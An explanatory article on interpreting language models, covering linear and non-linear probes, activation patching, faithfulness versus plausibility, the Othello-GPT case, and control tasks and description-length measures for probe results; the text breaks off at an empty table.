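# Explaining an opaque language model with probes, surrogate models and transparent designs

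## What it means to explain a model with another model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of writing. Engineers do not write the rules the model uses to reach an answer, and the weights have no labels describing what they do. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules in a form that a person can follow.

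Much of this research uses a second model to explain a language model, called the source model. Researchers train small predictors on the numbers inside the source model, build simpler models that imitate it, or train a new language model whose inner parts have readable meanings from the start. They often measure the second model's accuracy directly, and need a further argument to draw a conclusion about the source model.

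### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments. A transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which works on one token position at a time. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

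Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. For one token position, and leaving out a rescaling step,

x(l) = x(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

where x(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) the output of the attention block and m(l) the output of the feedforward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

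After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final activation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so that the log-probability of a token t is

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp z(s),

with z for the logits and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Since the final activation is a sum and the unembedding is linear, every logit is a sum too, with one term for each component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how researchers use this to measure what each component contributes directly to the predicted token. A score of that sort is an attribution. It leaves out whatever the component does indirectly, by changing the input of later layers.

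A single coordinate of an activation need not stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix attached to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers have mostly looked for meaning in directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, one can measure a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and change it by adding a multiple of the direction, as in the old finding that adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a result near "queen".

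Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which every concept that a network uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some concepts do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form is hard to refute. Test results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear predictors distinguished black discs from white ones in its activations with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" discs from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. They conclude that a claim about a linear representation must specify the model, layer, concept and dataset to be testable.

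### Deleting and swapping activations

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see how the output responds. The simplest is ablation, which deletes part of the input or sets an internal component to zero or to its average value. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher sets the output of one feedforward block to zero, runs the prompt again and finds that "Rome" loses most of its probability. The block matters for the answer, but this result doesn't show why. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations hold several facts at once, such as that the sentence is in English, that it concerns this landmark and that it states a location. Damage to any of these could have lowered the probability of "Rome".

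Activation patching narrows the question by replacing an activation with one from another run. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one block, then runs a matching prompt about the Colosseum and overwrites that block's output with the saved values. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the swap changes little except the landmark. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched activation carries information about which landmark it is. If the saved values came from a French prompt about the Colosseum, the same procedure would test for information about the language instead.

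Deleting a component and swapping in its value from another run can lead to different conclusions about its role. In an invented example, two components each add 0.5 to the margin by which "Rome" beats "Paris". Deleting either one leaves a margin of 0.5, so the model still answers "Rome" and neither component looks necessary. But each component contributes −1 in the Louvre run, and swapping that value into either one brings the margin to −0.5. This flips the answer, so each component looks sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist for any number of components, two or more, in an idealised model where the two interventions depend on different quantities. Real networks have a related kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 0.7 of the effect of a deleted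 one, which makes the deleted component look less important than it was.

### Probes, stand-ins and transparent designs

A probe is a separate predictor trained to read a chosen property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from the source model's frozen activations. It does not change how the source model runs. Accurate predictions show that a probe of that type can decode the property from those activations. How much this reveals about the source model depends on how much the probe can learn by itself.

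A surrogate is a separate model, such as a short decision tree, that a researcher trains to give the same outputs as the source model. The surrogate's own workings then serve as the explanation. A replacement model is a closer copy of the source model, made by swapping some of its parts for sparse approximations, in which few units are active at once and each is easier to interpret.

An intrinsically interpretable model needs no second model to explain it, because its readable components compute the output. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., ACL 2026) uses a criterion called causal necessity to decide whether a method is intrinsic. The method's interpretable components must lie on the path that computes the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe doesn't meet this criterion, because rewriting or deleting it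 leaves the source model's answer unchanged. A concept bottleneck model does, because it predicts scores for a list of human-named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone, so editing a score can change the answer.

Some designs fall in between. Hybrid bottleneck models, which Gao and colleagues count as intrinsic, add a side channel that lets other information bypass the named concepts. This limits the loss of capability, but part of the answer may then come from unlabelled numbers.

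The criterion also depends heavily on what counts as "interpretable". Every neuron in an ordinary transformer lies on the computation path and would alter some output if changed, but few people would call those neurons readable. A named component on the path can also respond to something other than what its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. They gave the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, though later experiments cast doubt on that. Gao and colleagues concede that the explanations from current designs may also look convincing but misdescribe the model's reasoning.

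### Present, used, computed in the same way

Three separate questions are easy to run together when a second model performs well:

- Is the information present in the source model's activations?
- Does the source model use it?
- Does the explanation compute the answer in the same way as the source model?

A probe can test whether a model encodes a piece of information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, since information is used only if removing or changing it alters the output in the expected way. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words, and a probe would have found both, although neither had any bearing on the task's labels.

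Lincroft and colleagues show the gap on a single prompt. In a run about the Eiffel Tower, they took the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" and applied the unembedding to it early, which is called the logit lens. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they patched the same activation into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The top-ranked word was therefore a poor guide to what the activation would do in that prompt. The patch showed that the activation could change the city, but not how the later layers turned it into an answer, which is the subject of the last question.

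An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation that the source model performs. Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, is how convincing it is to people. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If readers were asked how they would solve the task themselves, and their answer was given back to them as the explanation, it would be entirely plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

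An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no special role in the model's answer.

Output fidelity is how closely an explaining model reproduces the source model's outputs, and researchers usually report it as a percentage of agreement. Using it to measure faithfulness requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in many existing tests. Low fidelity does count against an explanation, because one that gives different answers from the model cannot be a full account of the model's computation.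 But two models can make the same predictions and reason differently, as Lyu and colleagues argue using the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list through different procedures.

### Two programs with the same outputs

Two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One uses a loop that starts at zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other computes n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, the loop's running total goes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula program computes 5, then 20, then 10. Mathematically, the two programs give the same result for every n.

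If the formula program is the opaque one and the loop is offered as its explanation, output fidelity is 100 per cent. Plausibility is also high, since many people would add the numbers that way. But the loop describes the wrong mechanism, as an intervention shows. When n is 4, overwriting the loop's running total of 6 with zero just before the last step makes it return 4. The formula program has no running total to overwrite. A probe could also mislead. The formula program never computes 6 when n is 4, but it does hold n, so a probe able to multiply could compute (n − 1)n/2 itself and report the "running total" correctly every time.

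The difference also matters for prediction. On a machine whose whole numbers go up to 255 and then wrap round to zero, the programs agree for every n from 1 to 15. At n = 16, the loop returns the right answer, 136. The formula program first computes 16 × 17 = 272, which wraps round to 16, then halves that and returns 8. Someone who had tested the explanation only on the first fifteen cases would have had no sign that it fails on the next.

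Trained networks can also behave the same but differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far, all of which reached 100 per cent accuracy. The experimenters tested every possible set of hidden units, swapping in activations from a different input to find the smallest set that carried the answer in more than 90 per cent of trials. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The counts depend partly on the threshold, so a difference of one unit need not mean a different algorithm. Still, perfect accuracy did not determine the size of the circuit, the small set of connected components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour.

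A harder problem is that several explanations may fit the same network, even under intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions. More than one circuit reproduced a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm matched its internal states under causal tests. If that holds for large models, current tests cannot settle whether an explanation computes the answer "in the same way" as the model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers one response, an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying what it is.

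In practice, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so researchers should replace the yes-or-no judgment with a measure of how faithful the explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

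## What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which it predicts the chosen property correctly. A single score doesn't show how much of that success comes from the source model's activations and how much from the probe's own calculations.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of grammatical number. She collects a few thousand sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and labels the subject of each as singular or plural. She runs the sentences through the source model, whose weights stay frozen, and saves the activation at the word before the verb ("cabinet" here) after every layer. For each layer, she trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the saved activation, using about 80 per cent of the sentences. She then gets one accuracy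 score per layer by testing each probe on the remaining sentences, because a probe with enough adjustable weights could memorise its training set.

The usual choice of classifier is a linear probe,

p = softmax(Wx + b),

where x is the activation, W has one row of weights for each label, and b is a list of offsets. Each row of W picks out a direction, and the label's score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. With two labels this is logistic regression. A more expressive choice adds a hidden layer:

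p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

Here W₁ computes a set of weighted sums, called hidden units. ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero, and W₂ combines the results. A probe with more hidden units can learn a wider range of functions.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave probes their name. Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to every stage of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports that others had trained classifiers on word vectors the year before Alain and Bengio's paper. In ResNet-50, an image network with 1,000 possible labels, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last block. But a high score need not reflect anything the network learned. When Alain and Bengio probed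 a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent.

Belinkov notes that a probing score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the source model and its training data. A researcher can't tell whether a score of 87.8, the review's example, is high or low without something to compare it with.

### Two bits and whether they differ

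The choice of probe can decide the result. Suppose a network stores two unrelated yes-or-no facts, a and b, along separate directions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. All four combinations are equally common. A researcher trains a probe to predict whether a differs from b, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

A logistic regression probe gives each case the score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability. In the two cases where the bits differ, the scores are w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c, which average to c. In the two cases where they match, the scores are w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c, which also average to c. No choice of weights can give the "differ" cases a higher average score than the "match" cases. Any weight that helps with one case hurts equally with its partner, and the logistic loss penalises a wrong score more than it rewards a right score of the same size. The best solution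 therefore sets every weight to zero and predicts 0.5 everywhere. (A straight line can classify three of the four cases correctly, but logistic regression does not choose it, because its loss is higher.)

A probe with two hidden units solves the problem exactly:

| a | b | Do they differ? | ReLU(a − b − 1) | ReLU(b − a − 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
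| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network stores only two bits, a and b, and a probe predicts their XOR from the network's activations with perfect accuracy. The activations contain enough information to determine whether a and b differ, but the probe does the comparison. A probe with enough hidden units can learn any of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two bits from these activations, so its perfect score on XOR gives no reason to think that the network treats XOR differently from the other fifteen.

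A second network might compute the XOR itself and write the result along a third direction. Logistic regression would then succeed by reading that direction. The hidden-layer probe would score 100 per cent on both networks, so its accuracy would not show whether a network had computed the XOR.

### Why an unlimited probe reveals little

The example is an instance of a general result in information theory. The mutual information between a label T and an activation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

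I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. A source model computes its activations from the input sentence S and nothing else. According to the data processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about the label but cannot add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. The argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. This assumption is mild in theory, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many real vectors, but the limited precision of computer arithmetic could make it false in practice. If it holds, a probe with no limit on what it can compute could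 recover the sentence from the activations and then work out any property of it. The argument doesn't require BERT to have learned any grammar, so it would also apply to a network with random weights, provided that each sentence still produced different activations.

The same framework leads Pimentel and colleagues to reject the common preference for simple probes. If a probe assigns probabilities q to the labels, its average loss is an upper bound on H(T | R), so

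I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss(q).

A probe with a lower loss brings the bound on mutual information closer to the true value. On this view, the way to measure how much information the activations hold is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. There is then no real choice between saying that the representation encodes the structure and saying that the probe has "just learned the task", because the two don't differ in terms of mutual information.

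Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because they determine which word is present. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, however, the estimates favoured BERT in only five languages. The estimated gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, and they attribute the Turkish result to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a limited training set. They conclude that researchers should work on defining how easy a property is to extract, because the total amount of information is so uninformative about the model.

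### Information for a limited reader

Alain and Bengio had made a similar point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file in hexadecimal code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the lion in time to run only from the picture. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition by fixing in advance which predictors the reader may use.

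Call the permitted set of predictors V. Each predictor f takes an activation x, or no activation at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

The V-information is the improvement that comes from seeing the activation:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

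V must also include predictors that ignore the activation, such as a probe with its weights set to zero. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

In the XOR example, half of the cases are "differ" and half are "match", so without the activation there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Even with the activation, the best logistic predictor gives a probability of 0.5 in every case. Its loss is therefore −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

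For the hidden-layer family, let h be the sum in the last column of the table, and let the probe predict "differ" with probability σ(k(2h − 1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and k is a positive number. Every case then has a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k)). The loss is 0.45 bits at k = 1 and 0.01 bits at k = 5, and it approaches zero as k grows. The definition uses this limit, so the V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The two calculations use the same activations and labels and differ only in the probe family.

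Computation can therefore create usable information, but it cannot create mutual information. If the network writes the XOR along a third direction, the V-information for the logistic family rises from 0 bits to 1. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, but a reader who cannot decrypt the message can use only the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to learned representations, which can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it if they encode the label in a strongly non-linear way.

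This makes a probing score an estimate of how much information one family of probes can extract, but it doesn't determine which family to choose. Xu and colleagues note that a family that is too simple may miss the relationship, while a very expressive one may overfit. Their guarantee on how close an estimate comes to the true value also weakens as the family becomes more complex.

### The Othello case

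The best-known case of a linear and a non-linear probe giving different results involves the Othello model introduced earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current state of the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

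In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The network received only sequences of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. On the ordinary test games, its top prediction was still illegal just 0.02 per cent of the time.

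They then used probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong after each layer, in the trained network and in one with random weights.

| After layer | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, random weights | Hidden-layer probe, trained network | Hidden-layer probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
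| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. One that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong about half as often, 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better than that, so they seem to have learned which squares held a disc but very little about its colour. The non-linear probes recovered nearly the whole board from the trained network but not from one with random weights, so they were unlikely to be reconstructing the game from the moves by themselves.

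Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used this information. They chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activation x by gradient descent until the non-linear probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss on the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The evidence suggested that Othello-GPT had a picture of the board, used it to choose moves and stored it non-linearly.

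Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted the last part. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black and white take alternate turns, so the neuron was responding to whether each disc belonged to the player moving or to the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so "mine" and "yours" are more convenient categories than black and white.

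Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that with the new labels, linear probes were 90.9 per cent accurate on the activations entering the first layer and 99.6 per cent accurate on those after the sixth.

Linear probes probably failed to classify discs as black or white because a disc's colour is the XOR of two features, whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move, and a linear probe cannot compute XOR. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Nanda speculates that the non-linear probe combined these two features. If so, the network had computed which player owned each disc, and the probe converted that into black and white.

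The new probes also made interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αd,

with d for the direction. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent through the non-linear probe. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02, against 0.11 for the non-linear method. They had to change several layers at once for the edit to work well.

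For flipped discs, the two kinds of intervention worked almost equally well, even though they were based on probes that suggested different accounts of how the network stores the board. The success of the original intervention showed that the probe relied on information the network used, but not that the network stored that information in terms of black and white.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) intervened along linear directions at individual layers and found that this influenced the next move at certain layers. The network appears to start using the board about halfway through its layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that such models learn the board. But the board does not fully explain Othello-GPT's play, because from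 about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions in those positions, so they suggest that the network may have several circuits for choosing moves.

### Simple probes or powerful ones

One argument for simple probes is that attention heads and neurons, apart from a rescaling step, begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A neuron in the next layer can therefore extract in one step whatever a linear probe can decode. Nanda argues that if networks store features as directions, the model has already computed any feature that a linear probe finds. A non-linear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails may be combining simpler features itself.

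Othello-GPT was a fair test of that view. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both academic papers on Othello-GPT, had expected the representation itself to be non-linear. Olah was right, though Nanda warns against extrapolating from a small network trained on a game to language models.

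A linear description also makes further analysis easier, because the residual stream is a sum and a linear probe's score therefore splits into one contribution per component. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the network finds empty squares. A linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9 per cent after it. The vectors that the block's heads wrote for a played move pointed almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square.

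The argument for powerful probes is that weak ones can miss information. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have seen an error rate near 20 per cent, not far below the 27 per cent for a model with random weights, and might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board. The non-linear probe showed that the information was present before anyone had found the labels that made a linear probe work. Pimentel and colleagues add that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of how hard the information is to extract, since one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. The restriction to linear probes can also seem arbitrary because each of the source model's feedforward blocks has a hidden layer, so a single block can compute the XOR of two stored bits, which a linear probe cannot do.

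Whether a representation is linear can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear one of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

Some concepts are not represented by a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. Moving an activation around such a circle changes a model's answers to questions like "Two days from Monday is" in the expected way, so the model uses the circle. A linear probe can identify the day by giving each day a direction that points to its place on the circle, but even perfect accuracy would not show that the days are arranged in a circle. Whether a linear probe succeeds also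 depends on what it is asked to distinguish. Within the plane of the circle, no linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to one another.

Linear probes can also succeed on properties that a model has no obvious reason to compute. In Llama 2 13B, a linear probe can tell almost perfectly whether a statement either begins with "Alice:" or contains the word "not", but not both. When the model's weights are shuffled, a linear probe does no better on this combination, called an XOR, than the 75 per cent accuracy that a straight line can reach from the two features alone. Training therefore contributes something, but the combination may be a by-product of other calculations. If so, even a linear probe's success is weak evidence that the model treats the property as a concept.

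Researchers can avoid choosing a single probe by reporting accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex. Belinkov describes a proposal to do this. Belinkov also notes that several studies found complex probes more accurate than simple ones but got the same ranking of representations from both, although the ranking can reverse when researchers subtract a probe's accuracy on randomised labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Reporting a range would be informative in the example of the two stored bits, where a probe with no hidden units would predict the XOR no better than chance, a probe with one hidden unit would get three of the four cases right, and a probe with two would get all four. If the network had computed the XOR itself, the probe with no hidden units would also get all four right.

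## Controls that separate the probe from the model

Researchers use controls to estimate how much each probe learned from its own training examples, which comparing several probes does not show. A control repeats the probing experiment with one thing changed, such as the labels or the source model's weights.

### Random labels for words

Many English words are nearly always the same part of speech. A probe that can tell which word an activation came from could memorise each word's part of speech from its training sentences ("cabinet" is a noun, "old" is an adjective) and tag most words in new sentences correctly. The source model would have contributed only the identity of each word.

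Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise such a list. Their control task for parts of speech has four steps:

1. For every distinct word in the dataset, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "cabinet" draws "verb", it counts as a verb everywhere.
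3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

The source model cannot have learned the random tags, because the experimenters invented them. The probe has to identify each word and output the tag it learned for that word. It can do no better than chance on words absent from its training sentences, which limits control accuracy.

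Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks to combine each word with its context. The table gives percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressing the activation to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
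| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the full linear probe with the large hidden-layer probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so almost all of the extra capacity went into memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it lowered the selectivity of the large hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 4.1.

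The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, that the word has a plural ending and that it is part of a name. If so, the probe made a distinction that ELMo may not make.

Selectivity does not reliably reveal when a probe does that kind of calculation. In the earlier XOR example, a probe with two hidden units could compare the stored bits but would have far too little capacity to memorise tags for thousands of words. It would therefore look highly selective even though it did the comparison itself.

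### Random networks as a baseline

An untrained baseline runs the same analysis, with the same labels, on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang built one from ELMo by keeping its trained word vectors and randomising the layer that adds context, then compared it with ELMo's two trained layers. The control accuracies in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | Selectivity |
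|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Random networks can score this well because their outputs still identify the word. A random layer scrambles the coordinates of a word's vector, but it rarely sends two different words to the same place, so a probe can still learn which label goes with each word. A random recurrent layer also mixes in traces of the neighbouring words, which help the probe label words such as "rental" that can be a noun or an adjective.

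Probes predicted parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained layer, but they were 10.5 points less accurate at predicting the random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer could rely less on word identity and must have used something ELMo had learned, which the small gain in accuracy would not show on its own. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, and several earlier studies had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang instead explain the difference by the probes' greater ability to use word identity in the first layer.

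This inference is plausible but incomplete, because selectivity could rise even if the layer had added no information from the sentence. To predict random tags, the probe must recognise each individual word, but to predict real tags it only needs to recognise a group of similar words. A layer that made individual words harder to tell apart but kept the groups distinct would therefore raise selectivity.

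The strength of the baseline also depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised all the parameters of GPT-2, including the word vectors. A hidden-layer probe then tagged 47.9 per cent of words correctly, against 94.0 per cent on the trained model and 12.6 per cent for always guessing the most common tag. Their dataset and training procedure differed from Hewitt and Liang's, so the word vectors may not explain the whole drop. Comparing the trained model with a fully random baseline tests what the entire network learned, while keeping the trained word vectors in the baseline limits the test to what the later layers learned.

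An untrained baseline accounts for what the architecture and the input provide without any learning, but not for everything a probe might exploit. Training can make words easier to tell apart, so a memorising probe could score higher on the trained model than on the untrained one even if the model has learned no grammar.

### Counting the bits

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much data or capacity it needed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both the probe's performance and the data or capacity it needed by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels.

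In this thought experiment, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a probe that gave the correct label a probability of p, an ideal code would need −log₂ p bits for that label, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the sender needs extra bits to account for it.

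The online code charges for the probe indirectly. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain. The total length is

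L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum runs from i = 1 to the last block but one.

Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags. The table shows invented probabilities for a set of real tags and a set of random ones. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

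| Labels sent | Examples the probe has seen | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Random tags: probability | Random tags: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
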